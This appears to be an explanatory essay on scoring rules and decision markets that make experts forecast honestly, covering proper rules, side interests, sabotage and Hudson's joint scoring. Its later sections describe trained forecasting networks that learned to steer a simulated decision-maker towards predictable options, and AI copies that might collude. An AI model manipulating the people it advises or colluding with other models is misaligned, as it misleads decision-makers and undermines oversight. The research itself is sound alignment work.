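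The asymmetric rule is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. A smaller bonus may not be enough to make the expert prefer the better show. With a bonus of 0.5, an honest expert expects −0.0625 from a show with a 25% chance of success and −0.04 from one with a 10% chance, so she would still rather see the worse show on air. Her expected pay rises with the chance of success over the whole range of probabilities only if the bonus is at least 1.

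### Selling the expert shares

The broadcaster can also apply the same rule by selling the expert shares that pay $1 if the show succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises steadily by 50 cents for each share she buys. If A airs, she keeps buying until the price reaches 50 cents, which is what she thinks a share is worth. By then she has bought one share at an average price of 25 cents. If B airs, she stops when the price reaches 25 cents, and has paid 6.25 cents for half a share. In general, she buys 2p shares for p² dollars, and her profit or loss is the same as under the asymmetric rule.

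Owning shares makes the expert want a successful show, and the broadcaster can infer how likely she thinks success is from the price at which she stops buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer study a model in which the expert recommends one option and predicts its outcome, and the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. A rule is proper if it never tempts the expert to give a bad recommendation or a false prediction. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every proper rule gives or sells the expert shares in the decision-maker's *utility*, a number for how much the decision-maker values each outcome, such as the profit in dollars.

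Suppose a company is considering a new product, and the expert expects a profit of $60 million if it launches and $40 million if it doesn't. Each share pays her $1 per million dollars of profit, and the price rises by $1 with each share she buys. If she recommends the launch, she buys 60 shares for $1,800 and expects them to pay $3,600. If she recommends against it, she buys 40 shares for $800 and expects them to pay $1,600. So she expects to gain $1,800 from the right recommendation and $800 from the wrong one.

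The company could give her 100 shares instead. She would still recommend the launch, but the company would learn nothing about how much profit she expects. If it offered her more shares at a single price of $50 and she bought them, the company would learn only that she expects more than $50 million. Only a continuous range of prices would reveal the exact figure. The prices must also be the same whichever option she recommends, because a discount on shares in one option would give her a reason to recommend that option.

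### Why the expert can't be paid for predicting anything else

An accuracy score can reward an expert for accurately forecasting every possible outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that under a proper rule for recommendations, the decision-maker can strictly reward the expert only for accurately estimating the recommended option's expected utility. She can't also reward accurate estimates of, for example, the option's risk or the probability of one particular outcome.

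Suppose a safe plan always makes a profit of $50 million, and a gamble is equally likely to make nothing or $100 million. Both have an expected profit of $50 million, so the expert's expected pay must also be the same for both if she is to advise honestly. If she expected more pay from the gamble, she would still recommend it when its expected profit was slightly lower than the safe plan's.

Now suppose she reports that the recommended plan has a 25% chance of making nothing, a 50% chance of making $50 million and a 25% chance of making $100 million. If this is true, the expected profit is again $50 million, so her expected pay is the same as for an honest report about the safe plan or the gamble. If the plan is actually one of those two, the false report can't have a higher expected pay than an honest one. But the reported probabilities are an even mixture of the safe plan's and the gamble's,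 so her expected pay when the report is true is the average of two amounts: her expected pay from making the same report about the safe plan, and from making it about the gamble. Since neither amount can be above that average, both must equal it, and she loses no expected pay by making the false report about either plan.

By the same argument, the payment has to take the form of shares. For this report, the expert's pay at a profit of $50 million must equal the average of her pay at zero and at $100 million. Pay plotted against profit must therefore be a straight line, whose slope is the number of shares she holds. The slope can't be negative, or she would prefer lower profits.

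For a yes-or-no outcome, this restriction loses no information, because the expected utility determines the probability of success. It matters more to a company that also wants to know its risk of bankruptcy. The expert has no reason to lie about that risk, but also isn't rewarded for estimating it carefully.

A second expert may be able to fill the gap. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which one expert sometimes knows the best option and another knows the likely outcomes of every option. If the first expert recommends an option, the decision-maker always follows the recommendation, pays that expert a share of her utility, and uses the Brier score to score the second expert's forecast for that option. Scoring the forecast for accuracy is safe here because the second expert can't change the decision. If the first expert has no recommendation, the second makes one and receives a share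 of the decision-maker's utility instead.

### When the decision-maker has private information

In an earlier example, the expert hadn't seen the company's audit of its chief executive. Firing her would raise the share price by 10 whatever the audit found, but honest conditional forecasts made keeping her look better. An expert with a stake in the share price would instead recommend firing her, provided the board followed the recommendation.

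In other cases, the right choice may depend on what the decision-maker knows. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the expert give a separate recommendation for each thing the decision-maker might have learned. The company can sell the expert some shares that pay only if the audit was good and others that pay only if it was bad. It can also use the ordinary Brier score to reward her for predicting the audit's result, because her report cannot change what the auditors found.

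### Why experts must not bet against the project

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who thinks a price is too high can short-sell, which means selling shares she doesn't own and profiting if the price falls. Suppose a trader short-sells ten shares in the product example at $60 each, then persuades the company to cancel the launch. The shares are now worth $40 each, and she has made $200 by giving bad advice.

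Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the restrictions on paying one expert also apply to each member of a group, as long as the others' information doesn't rule out anything she might know about which option is best. No expert may then profit when the chosen option goes badly, so a mechanism that always takes the best option can't allow short-selling. The market in the previous section could let traders buy shares in an option's failure only because the organiser took every option with some probability.

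Oesterheld and Conitzer give one design that works with several experts. Each expert reports her private information and a recommendation for every combination of information the others might have. The decision-maker uses the others' reports to look up each expert's recommendation, follows the majority, and pays each expert with shares. If everyone else is honest, no expert can gain by lying. This guarantee depends on the others' honesty, so it is weaker than the one a market gives a trader who considers only her current trade.

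The restriction also prevents the decision-maker from paying experts according to how much they change the decision-maker's mind. Suppose everyone expects a $60 million profit from launching the product. An expert might confirm this, or she might report that the launch would fail but a licensing deal would make $60 million. The second report is far more valuable, but if the expert has the same expectations about the company's profit and the other experts' information in both cases, her expected pay must be the same. Experts who know nothing useful may also expect to earn money from their shares.

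To avoid this, the decision-maker can base the number of shares she offers each expert on how useful that expert's information is likely to be. An expert with no useful information might then receive nothing. This encourages people to acquire relevant expertise, but it requires the decision-maker to judge the value of information before she has seen it.

### When a recommendation is enough

Sometimes the decision-maker only wants to know what to do. Chen and colleagues suggest that the energy company could offer an expert a percentage of its profit and ask whether to invest in solar or wind. The company can always follow the advice, without the random choice that Chen and colleagues' decision markets require.

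They also work out which decision-makers can get honest recommendations from a single expert in this way. There must be a convex function that gives a higher value to whichever of two outcome distributions the decision-maker strictly prefers, and it must have a tangent everywhere, including at the edges. The tangent construction for ordinary scoring rules then turns this function into a payment rule. An honest expert's expected pay is the function's value for the recommended option, so the expert recommends the option the decision-maker would prefer.

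The condition is also necessary because the expert's best expected pay is always a convex function of the outcome probabilities, as with ordinary scoring rules. No payment rule can therefore make her follow preferences that a convex function can't represent.

Anyone who maximises expected utility meets the condition, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and a linear function is convex. This includes a company that dislikes financial risk and values its second million dollars less than its first. Someone who prefers a lottery to any certain outcome may not meet it. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug for two equally sick patients, and would rather toss a coin than choose either one. A convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends, so no payment rule gives the expert a strict reason to recommend the coin toss.

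If the function is strictly convex, Chen and colleagues' rule also rewards the expert for predicting the full distribution of outcomes. When the only outcomes are success and failure, p² is strictly convex and ranks options in the same order as p. The tangent construction turns it into Othman and Sandholm's rule. But with three or more outcomes, a decision-maker who maximises expected utility can't use a strictly convex function. The safe plan, the gamble and the mixture of the two were equally valuable to the company, but a strictly convex function would rank the mixture below at least one of the others. This agrees with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result.

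### Adding a small reward for accuracy

An expert who is paid a fixed percentage of the profit has no reason to forecast that profit accurately. In the television example, if she earns $1 for a success and nothing for a failure, she expects 50 cents whether she reports a 50% or a 90% chance of success for A, because A airs either way.

Boeken and colleagues show that the decision-maker can add an accuracy score to the expert's pay if she knows that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than some amount Δ. Their Theorem 4 assumes that the utility and the accuracy score both range from 0 to 1, and that the outcome is forecast-invariant, meaning that the report does not change how likely each outcome is under a given option. The expert earns the decision-maker's utility plus Δ times the accuracy score. If the score is strictly proper, the expert has a strict reason to be honest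 about the option taken, and still wants the decision-maker to take the best option.

In the television example, suppose a success is worth 1, Δ is 0.2, and the accuracy score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. An honest expert's expected pay is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If she reports 90% for A, A still airs but her expected pay falls to 0.618. If she gets B on air by understating A, she gains a little on accuracy but loses much more on utility, and her expected pay falls to about 0.41.

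When the only outcomes are success and failure, the Brier score works without the gap. The bonus can have the same weight as the utility, which gives Othman and Sandholm's rule again, apart from a constant. The gap matters when there are more outcomes. Suppose launching a product leads to one of ten equally likely results, worth 0.5 on average, while cancelling it leads to a single known result worth 0.45. If the accuracy score is the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecast scores 0.55 for the launch and 1 for cancellation.

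| Weight on accuracy | Expected pay if she recommends launching | Expected pay if she recommends cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 0.522 | 0.49 |

The larger weight exceeds the true gap of 0.05, so it leads her to recommend cancelling. The smaller weight is safe. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer, who consider all possible beliefs, including those under which two options are almost tied. For any positive weight, some pair of options is close enough for accuracy to change the recommendation. The assumption about Δ rules out such pairs.

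Boeken and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker might know the gap when she is considering a high-risk, high-reward action, such as an operation or a bold marketing campaign. She would have to know that the options are far apart without knowing which is better. A surgeon may be confident that an operation will either greatly help a patient or seriously harm them, but an expert who is unsure which will happen might still consider operating about as good as not operating. The assumption would then fail, because it is about expected utility.

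But a wrong guess about the gap does only limited harm. The accuracy score can change the expert's pay by at most Δ, so she never gains by steering the decision-maker to an option whose expected utility is more than Δ below the best. A decision-maker who is unsure of the gap can give the accuracy score a small weight and accept a small possible loss, but the expert then has only a weak reason to forecast carefully.

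### Specifying and measuring success

All these rules require someone to put a value on what happened. That is easy for a company that cares only about profit, but much harder for a government choosing a health policy. Hudson objects to this requirement and proposes avoiding it by making experts compete.

The decision-maker can read the expert's forecasts, choose an option using her own judgement, and wait to see what happens. She then only has to say how much the outcome that occurred is worth to her, so she doesn't need a formula that covers every outcome in advance. This may be easier than comparing long lists of probabilities for things that may never happen.

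But this gives both sides a reason to distort the valuation. The decision-maker pays less if she says she is disappointed, so the expert may not trust her to be fair. The expert does best by recommending whatever will look good when the decision-maker judges it, even if its faults appear later. Agreeing on a formula beforehand removes the decision-maker's discretion, but the formula may leave out something she cares about.

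Suppose an expert receives 1% of this year's profit. A plan to cut maintenance would raise this year's profit by $5 million and reduce later profits by $20 million. She gains $50,000 if the company adopts the plan. Her share aligns her interests with this year's profit, but the theorems do not cover how well this year's profit represents what the company wants.

The expert may also be able to influence the measurement. If she owns 60 of the shares in the product example and helps prepare the accounts, she earns $600 by overstating profit by $10 million. An accuracy score can also tempt her to tamper with the accounts, but only to make them agree with her forecast. With shares, she always gains from a higher figure, and she buys more shares when her forecast is more optimistic. Someone independent therefore has to measure the results.

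### Who bears the risk

Under the asymmetric rule with $1,000 units, an honest expert earns $750 if A succeeds but owes $250 if it fails. The broadcaster could add a fixed fee of $1,000 so that the expert never owes anything, but this raises her average pay from $250 to $1,250. Giving her a few free shares also protects her from losses and costs less, but then the broadcaster learns nothing about her forecast from them.

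An expert who dislikes risk may also recommend a plan that is worse for the decision-maker. Suppose she has a 1% stake in a company's profit, and the company must choose between a plan that will certainly make $1 million and one that is equally likely to make nothing or $3 million. The risky plan has the higher expected profit, but she is choosing between a certain $10,000 and an even chance of $30,000 or nothing. If she is cautious enough, she will recommend the safe plan. That is bad advice for a company that owns many such projects and cares only about their average profit.

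The problem is milder for yes-or-no outcomes. A cautious expert still prefers the show with the better chance, because her shares pay only if the show succeeds. But she buys fewer of them than an expert who doesn't mind risk, so the broadcaster will think she is more pessimistic than she is.

One remedy is to pay the expert in lottery tickets. The company could offer a single $30,000 prize and make her chance of winning proportional to its profit, reaching 100% at $3 million. The safe plan then gives her a one-in-three chance of the prize, and the risky plan gives her a one-in-two chance. Since she either wins the prize or gets nothing, even a cautious expert prefers the plan with the better chance. The company has to know the highest possible profit to set this up, and the expert has to accept that a good recommendation may earn her nothing.

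Chen and colleagues assume that the expert doesn't mind risk, and consider this reasonable when the rewards are fairly small. But even a minor outside interest can outweigh small rewards.

### Experts who prefer certain options

So far the expert has had no interest in the decision apart from her pay. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012) drops this assumption. For example, a division head whose unit would develop a new product may exaggerate the demand for it. An earlier working-paper version (Boutilier 2011) uses a simpler example. A mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it.

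Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the kickback is $50. She pays the forecaster $100 × (1 − the Brier penalty). The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%.

| Forecast | Venue | Expected fee | Kickback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | Park | $79 | $0 | $79 |
| 40% (false) | Hall | $78 | $50 | $128 |

Lying lowers the forecaster's fee for accuracy by only $1 and earns her $50 from the owner. The mayor can remove this incentive by deducting $50 from the fee whenever she books the hall. The forecaster would then receive $28 from the mayor and $50 from the owner for a false forecast, a total of $78, which is $1 less than she would earn by being honest.

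Boutilier calls such a payment a *compensation rule* and proves that every proper one equals an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The expert doesn't need to know how the decision-maker will use the forecast, as long as she can check which decision was made and trusts the decision-maker to deduct the right amount afterwards. Without the deduction, keeping the decision-maker's plans secret weakens the expert's incentive to lie, since she can't tell which false forecast would work, but doesn't remove it.

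The deduction can discourage the expert from taking part. If the kickback were $90 and the forecaster thought there was a 50% chance of rain, the mayor would owe her an average fee of $75 and deduct $90, so she would lose $15 on average by accepting the job. She might do better to say nothing and hope the mayor booked the hall anyway, which would bring her the full $90. Adding $15 to the basic fee solves this, because she can then expect at least $90 in total from an honest forecast.

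A cheaper rule also keeps the expert willing to take part in every case. It pays her the difference between what she would have gained from her favourite decision and what she gained from the actual one. In the example with the $50 kickback, the mayor would pay the forecaster $50 after choosing the park and nothing after choosing the hall. Counting the kickback, the forecaster gets $50 either way, so she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to forecast carefully. Boutilier proves that any proper rule that pays less will sometimes make the expert prefer to stay out.

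For these reasons, Boutilier advises seeking forecasts from experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are already close to the decision-maker's. An organisation can also require its employees to give forecasts, even if the deduction leaves some of them worse off.

### When the stake is only roughly known

The mayor may not know the exact size of the kickback. Boutilier proves that if she knows each of the expert's possible gains to within some amount δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. If she estimates them all the same way, for example by always using the midpoint of the range, the limit falls to δ.

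Even a small remaining incentive can lead the forecaster to tell a large lie if the penalty for inaccuracy is low. Suppose the mayor deducts $50 but the kickback is really $60, so the forecaster still gains $10 from a booking. With a $100 Brier score, moving the forecast by 30 points costs her only $9. She will report 40% whenever she believes the chance of rain is between about 8% and 40%, and the mayor will often book the hall on days that are almost certain to be dry. If the mayor multiplies the score by ten, the forecaster lies only when her belief is between 30% and 40%. In that range the park and the hall are almost equally good, so the mayor loses little.

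The penalties need to be this severe only near 40%, because a lie matters only if it changes the decision. Boutilier shows that a decision-maker can limit her losses by making the score steeper near the points where her choice changes, especially where the wrong choice would do a lot of harm, and can save money by making it flatter elsewhere.

Boutilier's experts forecast something the decision can't change, such as the weather, so the decision-maker needn't worry that they will favour predictable options. In the television example, an expert may have a reason to favour the predictable option and also a personal interest in what airs. If she has a $200 interest in getting B on air, the asymmetric rule's penalty of $187.50 isn't enough to stop her. Deducting $200 whenever B airs gives her the same incentives as an expert with no side interest. This works only if the broadcaster knows about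 the interest, and a consultant who owns shares in a wind-turbine firm has a strong reason to hide them.

### Experts who can change the outcome themselves

Some experts can also influence the outcome after giving their forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company that runs a market on whether its product release will succeed. An employee who has bet on failure has a reason to sabotage the product. Similarly, a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it never rewards such actions.

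The Brier score is not principal-aligned. Suppose an employee forecasts a 25% chance of a successful release and earns $1,000 times 1 minus the Brier penalty. She gets $437.50 if the release succeeds and $937.50 if it fails, so she can earn up to $500 more by sabotaging it. Under the asymmetric rule, the same forecast earns her $437.50 after a success and costs her $62.50 after a failure, so she has a reason to help the release succeed.

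For a yes-or-no event, a scoring rule discourages sabotage if it pays the expert at least as much for success as for failure, whatever the forecast. The difference between the two payments is the slope of G, the honest expert's expected score, so G must never fall as success becomes more likely. This is similar to the condition for getting an honest choice of show under the max rule. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the two settings still differ, because a designer who uses principal-aligned rules only observes the outcome and pays for it, rather than choosing between options.

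Protection against sabotage becomes expensive with many experts. In an ordinary market, each trader earns the score of her forecast minus the score of the one before, so the organiser pays for only one forecast in total. But subtracting the earlier score can let a trader profit from the project's failure, even under the asymmetric rule. A trader who lowers the forecast from 50% to 25%, for example, loses $312.50 if the release succeeds and gains $187.50 if it fails.

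The company could instead pay every expert the full asymmetric score. If ten experts all forecast 50% and the release succeeds, it pays $7,500 instead of the $750 it would pay in a market that started from a forecast of zero. Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of cost is unavoidable. In the worst case, what a principal-aligned mechanism must pay, relative to a mechanism that ignores sabotage, grows in proportion to the number of experts. They find a similar result when the mechanism must allow for uncertainty about what the decision-maker wants, or when the experts can take only certain actions. A company could save money by excluding everyone who can affect the release, but those employees often know the most about whether it will succeed.

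## Making several experts compete

When a decision-maker consults several experts, any of them could expose another's lie. Whether they have a reason to do so depends on how the decision-maker pays them.

### Why a decision market is not enough

In the energy example from Chen and colleagues, the last trader gains by correcting the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 and falsely reporting that wind is hopeless, so that the company still invests in solar. Her pay under the same quadratic score as before is as follows.

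| Result of the solar investment | Her probability | Score of the old forecast (2/3) | Score of her forecast (1/3) | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1/3 | 7/9 | 1/9 | −2/3 |
| Loss | 2/3 | 1/9 | 7/9 | +2/3 |

On average she earns −2/9 + 4/9 = 2/9. Unlike the television expert, she isn't looking for a predictable outcome, because unpredictability lowers the old forecast's score as much as hers.

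The trick is risky if someone can trade after her. A later trader could make the company choose wind by raising the wind forecast back to 2/5, and would expect to earn 0.32 at her expense. This fits the urn experiment described earlier, in which manipulation disappeared once a second trader took part.

Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule can't fix decision markets, because a trader can still profit by exaggerating a worse option's chances. Suppose the market correctly gives show A a 50% chance but gives show B 60%, when B's true chance is 25%. A trader who corrects B to 25% puts A on air and earns nothing. If she lowers B only to 51%, B airs and she expects to earn about 0.055 under the Brier score. Every strictly proper rule has this flaw, because each rewards her for moving the forecast part of the way towards the truth. Even the asymmetric rule that works for a single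 expert fails here, because its bonus for success appears in both the old score and the new one and cancels out.

Othman and Sandholm then designed automated market makers, programs that quote prices to traders, to keep this manipulation as small as possible. They also considered two other kinds of market. A single market covering every combination of option and outcome, such as "A airs and succeeds", also had poor incentives. A market only on whether the outcome would occur, whichever option the decision-maker chose, could leave traders with no reason to trade. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets to make real decisions as generally a hard problem.

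### Paying for the margin over other experts

Hudson proposes a *joint scoring rule*, under which each expert receives her own score minus the average of the other experts' scores. Suppose two experts, Carla and David, forecast c and d for the show that airs, and its true chance of success is p. Under the Brier score, each has an expected penalty equal to the squared error plus p(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other leaves Carla with an expected payment of

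(d − p)² − (c − p)².

The unpredictability term has disappeared. Boeken and colleagues' divergence score also removes this term, but has to estimate it from repeated outcomes. Here a single outcome is enough, because both experts face the same uncertainty. Carla can't gain by making events more or less predictable, since either change would affect David's score just as much.

A decision market also subtracts one forecast's score from another's, but the first trader competes against the organiser's starting forecast. That forecast may be much less accurate for one option than for another, and no expert loses money when it is wrong. Under joint scoring, every forecast comes from an expert who loses money for its errors.

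The payments always add up to zero, so a decision-maker who adds a flat fee knows the total cost in advance. At $1,000 per unit of the Brier score, neither expert can lose more than $1,000. A fee of $1,000 each covers any loss, and the total cost is always $2,000.

Paying experts by the margin also differs from awarding a prize for the best score, which can distort forecasts even when nobody acts on them. Suppose ten experts all believe an event has a 70% chance, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 70%, she has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If she says 71%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%. Under joint scoring, the same change would lower her expected payment by 0.0001. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds that when there are many forecasters relative to the number of events, they report only probabilities of 0 or 1.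 The best forecaster may instead have an incentive to moderate her forecasts to protect her lead. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2025) proves that this can happen however many events the contest includes.

### Why the best option gets chosen

Removing the reward for manipulation doesn't guarantee a good decision. If Carla and David both report 20% for show A, then show B airs and both expect to earn zero, the same as if they had been honest. The decision rule has to give one of them a reason to report something different.

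In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker's rule is to believe the most favourable forecast for each option and then take the option that looks best. In the table, both experts honestly report 25% for B.

| Carla's report for A | David's report for A | Show that airs | Carla's expected pay | David's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
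| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | A | 0.09 | −0.09 |

If only Carla understates A, the rule uses David's prediction, so A airs and she loses 0.09. If both understate A, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth.

The general proof concerns *equilibria*, which are sets of reports in which no expert could gain by changing only her own. It assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. An expert who reports honestly about every option then expects a payment of at least zero, because no rival can have a better expected score than the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, every expert must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. So a set of reports can't be an equilibrium if any expert could expect to earn more than zero by changing hers.

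Suppose some forecasts make an option look better than A really is. For example, both experts might give B a 60% chance, so B airs. Carla can then lower her forecast for B to 25% without changing the decision, because the rule still goes by David's forecast. She would expect to earn 0.35² = 0.1225, so these reports aren't an equilibrium. If David alone had exaggerated, she would already expect to earn this amount.

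In equilibrium, then, no option looks better than A really is. Suppose David understates A. Carla can report 50%, which the rule will use. No other option looks better than that, so A airs and she profits from David's error, which means this isn't an equilibrium either. The only remaining possibility is that both experts are honest about A and A airs.

Hudson applies the idea to a hospital that predicts patients' risk of death. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A single predictor scored for accuracy does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, because the hospital then withholds care and the deaths are easy to predict. If two predictors made this claim, either could instead report the true 20% risk with care. The hospital would then provide the care, and the honest predictor would gain at least 0.7² = 0.49.

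### Forecasts for options not taken

The experts have no reason to lie about B, but they also have little reason to be careful about it. If one expert's error about B is large enough, a rival can exaggerate B's chances to get it on air and then profit from the error. How large the error must be depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, if David gives B less than about an 8% chance, Carla can gain by reporting slightly more than 50%. Under the Brier score, even a forecast of 0% would be safe for David, because Carla would lose more by exaggerating than she would gain from his error.

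A different decision rule gives experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option. It chooses an option on which the experts disagree, if there is one, and otherwise chooses the best option. An expert who lies about any option therefore risks having it chosen and being scored against a more accurate rival. But real experts make small errors, so they will almost always disagree about something, and the rule may choose a very bad option.

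Partial randomisation is more practical. Giving every option some chance, as Chen and colleagues require for strict properness, means sometimes taking even a disastrous one. Hudson shows that with joint scoring, the decision-maker can randomise only among options she finds acceptable and still strictly reward honesty about all of them. She again believes the most favourable forecast for each option, and her method of randomising must meet three conditions:

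- Making an option look better never rules it out.
- Making an option look worse never rules out a different one.
- Changing the forecast for an option that remains ruled out doesn't affect the other options' chances.

In equilibrium, she then chooses each option with the same probability as she would if she knew the truth. She doesn't have to divide any score by a small probability, so the payments stay modest. But experts have only a weak incentive to be accurate about options she rarely takes. If B has a 5% chance of airing, an expert who is wrong about it by 20 percentage points expects to lose only 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002.

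Hudson thinks this could help train AI systems to propose actions. Developers may want to reward a system for every good proposal, even though they can carry out only one. They would then have to rely on predictions about the others, and rewards based on manipulated predictions would train the system to propose whatever is easy to predict.

### Averaging the forecasts

Many decision-makers would find it hard to ignore the less favourable of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson proves that with two experts, the decision-maker can instead average their forecasts for each option and choose the option with the best average. This requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect, which is true of anyone who maximises expected utility.

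The proof doesn't extend to three experts, because one honest expert may be unable to outweigh two others. Suppose A has a 90% chance of success and B has 80%, but all three experts report 0% for A and 80% for B. If one of them changes her report, she can raise A's average to at most 33% and lower B's to no less than 53%. B still wins, and all three expect to earn zero. With only two experts, one could report 90% for A and 0% for B. A would then win with an average of 45% to B's 40%, and she would expect to earn 0.81 from the other expert's error.

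The preprint version of Hudson's paper gives two ways around this limit. Averaging works for any number of experts if they can change their reports as a group, because those who didn't tell a particular lie can gain by exposing it together. It also works if the decision-maker occasionally leaves a randomly chosen expert out of the average. The decision-maker could also pick one expert at random and take the option that expert rates best. But in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a longer and less formal account of the work, Hudson sees little reason to use more than two experts, since none of the results requires it.

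### Is there another scoring rule that works?

Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. Suppose a symmetric scoring rule leads the decision-maker to her best option without random choice, for any consistent preferences, and strictly rewards honesty about whichever option she takes. Then it must be a joint scoring rule of this kind, apart from an added payment that depends only on the other experts' forecasts. The theorem needs the honesty condition because a designer could otherwise change the payments for reports that nobody makes in equilibrium.

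Hudson concludes that AI systems are unlikely to acquire incentives for honesty by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The theorem supports this when scores are symmetric and choices are deterministic. It doesn't rule out giving experts a share of the decision-maker's results, which is asymmetric, or choosing an action at random and dividing scores by the probability of choosing it.

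### Searching through many options

Forecasts leave room for manipulation when the options are described too broadly. Hudson's example is a diner who asks about restaurants without saying what she would order. A predictor could tell her she won't enjoy her meal, leading her to order something cheap. She can prevent this by listing every dish at every restaurant, but that may produce thousands of options.

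A decision maker can search a long list by splitting it in half and asking the experts what will happen if she continues with each half. She keeps the more promising half and repeats until one option remains. A thousand options take about ten comparisons. The experts can work backwards from the last comparison, where the better of two single options wins, so they know that each half will eventually lead to its best option. An honest forecast for a half is therefore a forecast for its best option.

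With capable predictors, one comparison can be enough to choose the best option. The decision-maker asks an expert to predict which option she will choose and scores the prediction for accuracy. She then compares that option with all the others as a group. If the expert named anything but the best option, the group would win and the expert's prediction would be wrong. This saves the decision-maker from examining a long list, but the expert still has to find the best option.

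### Experiments with simulated decisions

Hudson tested joint scoring on neural networks in a simulated world with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences relied on the most favourable forecasts and chose partly at random, favouring the options that looked best.

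Hudson trained the networks to forecast using the logarithmic score and let the training take account of how each forecast changed the decision, so that manipulation would be easy to learn. The first experiment compared this ordinary training with two kinds of joint scoring. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other.

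| Training | Accuracy for the chosen option | Accuracy across all options | Decision-maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Joint score, either version | Improved | Improved | Kept rising |

The ordinary network scored best on the options the decision-maker chose because it steered her towards predictable ones. This manipulation reinforced itself during training. The worse the network's forecast for an option, the more it gained by steering her away from that option, and the less incentive it had to correct the forecast.

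In the second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to manipulate. Joint scoring against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and led to higher accuracy and utility than training that ignored the effect. Hudson suggests that when the two forecasts for an option differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker takes that option, which can help training escape a bad pattern. The main results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors, trained the network on historical data first, or limited the decision-maker to options of above-average appeal.

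These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about a system that plans how to influence people. When a network competes against an identical copy, the joint score is zero for every option, so changing the decision can't improve the score, and the success of that version mostly confirms the formula. The main experiments also gave every option some chance of being chosen, so they didn't directly test the theorem about always taking the best one. Hudson considers the theory more important than the experiments because the theory is meant to apply to systems that pursue goals more deliberately than these networks do.

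### When the experts know different things

The most serious limitation is the assumption that all the experts have the same knowledge. Suppose David knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both shows, and the broadcaster averages the forecasts. If Carla is honest, the averages are 50% for A and 37.5% for B, so A airs. David's forecast for A happens to be right, so she earns nothing. If she reports 20% for A, its average falls to 35%, B airs, and she earns 0.0625 because David's forecast for B is wrong. The lie and the gain are the same as in the original television example.

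Believing the most favourable forecast has a different weakness. If David sincerely but wrongly gives B a 60% chance, the broadcaster airs B regardless of what Carla says. Carla profits from his mistake and has no reason to correct it. David loses money, which may eventually drive him out, but by then the broadcaster has already aired the worse show.

Even two well-informed experts may not report their beliefs if each knows something the other doesn't. The decision-maker's choice reveals something about the other expert's report, so each expert does best by forecasting what will happen given that the decision-maker chooses the option, which may differ from what she expects now. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work with private information and came to doubt that one exists. Hudson conjectures that experts who repeatedly publish their forecasts could come to share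 the same beliefs, but it is difficult to rule out early lies meant to mislead the other experts. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* found in simulations that decision markets can combine different information, but the proofs of joint scoring don't cover experts who know different things.

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies a related problem in which several imperfectly informed advisers send signals to a decision-maker. It identifies a class of policies for acting on those signals under which full honesty is an equilibrium. This approach doesn't score forecasts against each other, so it doesn't fill the gap in Hudson's proof.

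With AI systems, a developer can give two copies of one model the same information, but this works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy assumes the other will always match its report, its expected score is zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest. Hudson's solution requires a model that follows causal decision theory, meaning that it considers only what its own action causes. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons this way and continues to. Two different models of similar ability might be safe for a while, because neither could easily guess where it had an advantage, but Hudson doesn't expect this to hold for very powerful models.

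### Collusion and outside interests

Carla and David's combined pay is always zero, so they can't increase it by colluding. But they also lose nothing by agreeing to report 20% for A. At $1,000 per unit, each could earn $90 by breaking the agreement, so a bribe of more than $90 each could be enough to sustain it.

One dishonest expert may be enough to mislead the broadcaster if it believes the most favourable forecasts. Suppose B's producer will pay David $200 if B airs. David can report 51% for B at an expected cost of only $68. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) points out that scoring rules for decisions don't screen for such private stakes. It designs contracts under which an expert reports both her stake and her belief. The decision-maker must pay for this information, and the cost can distort her decision.

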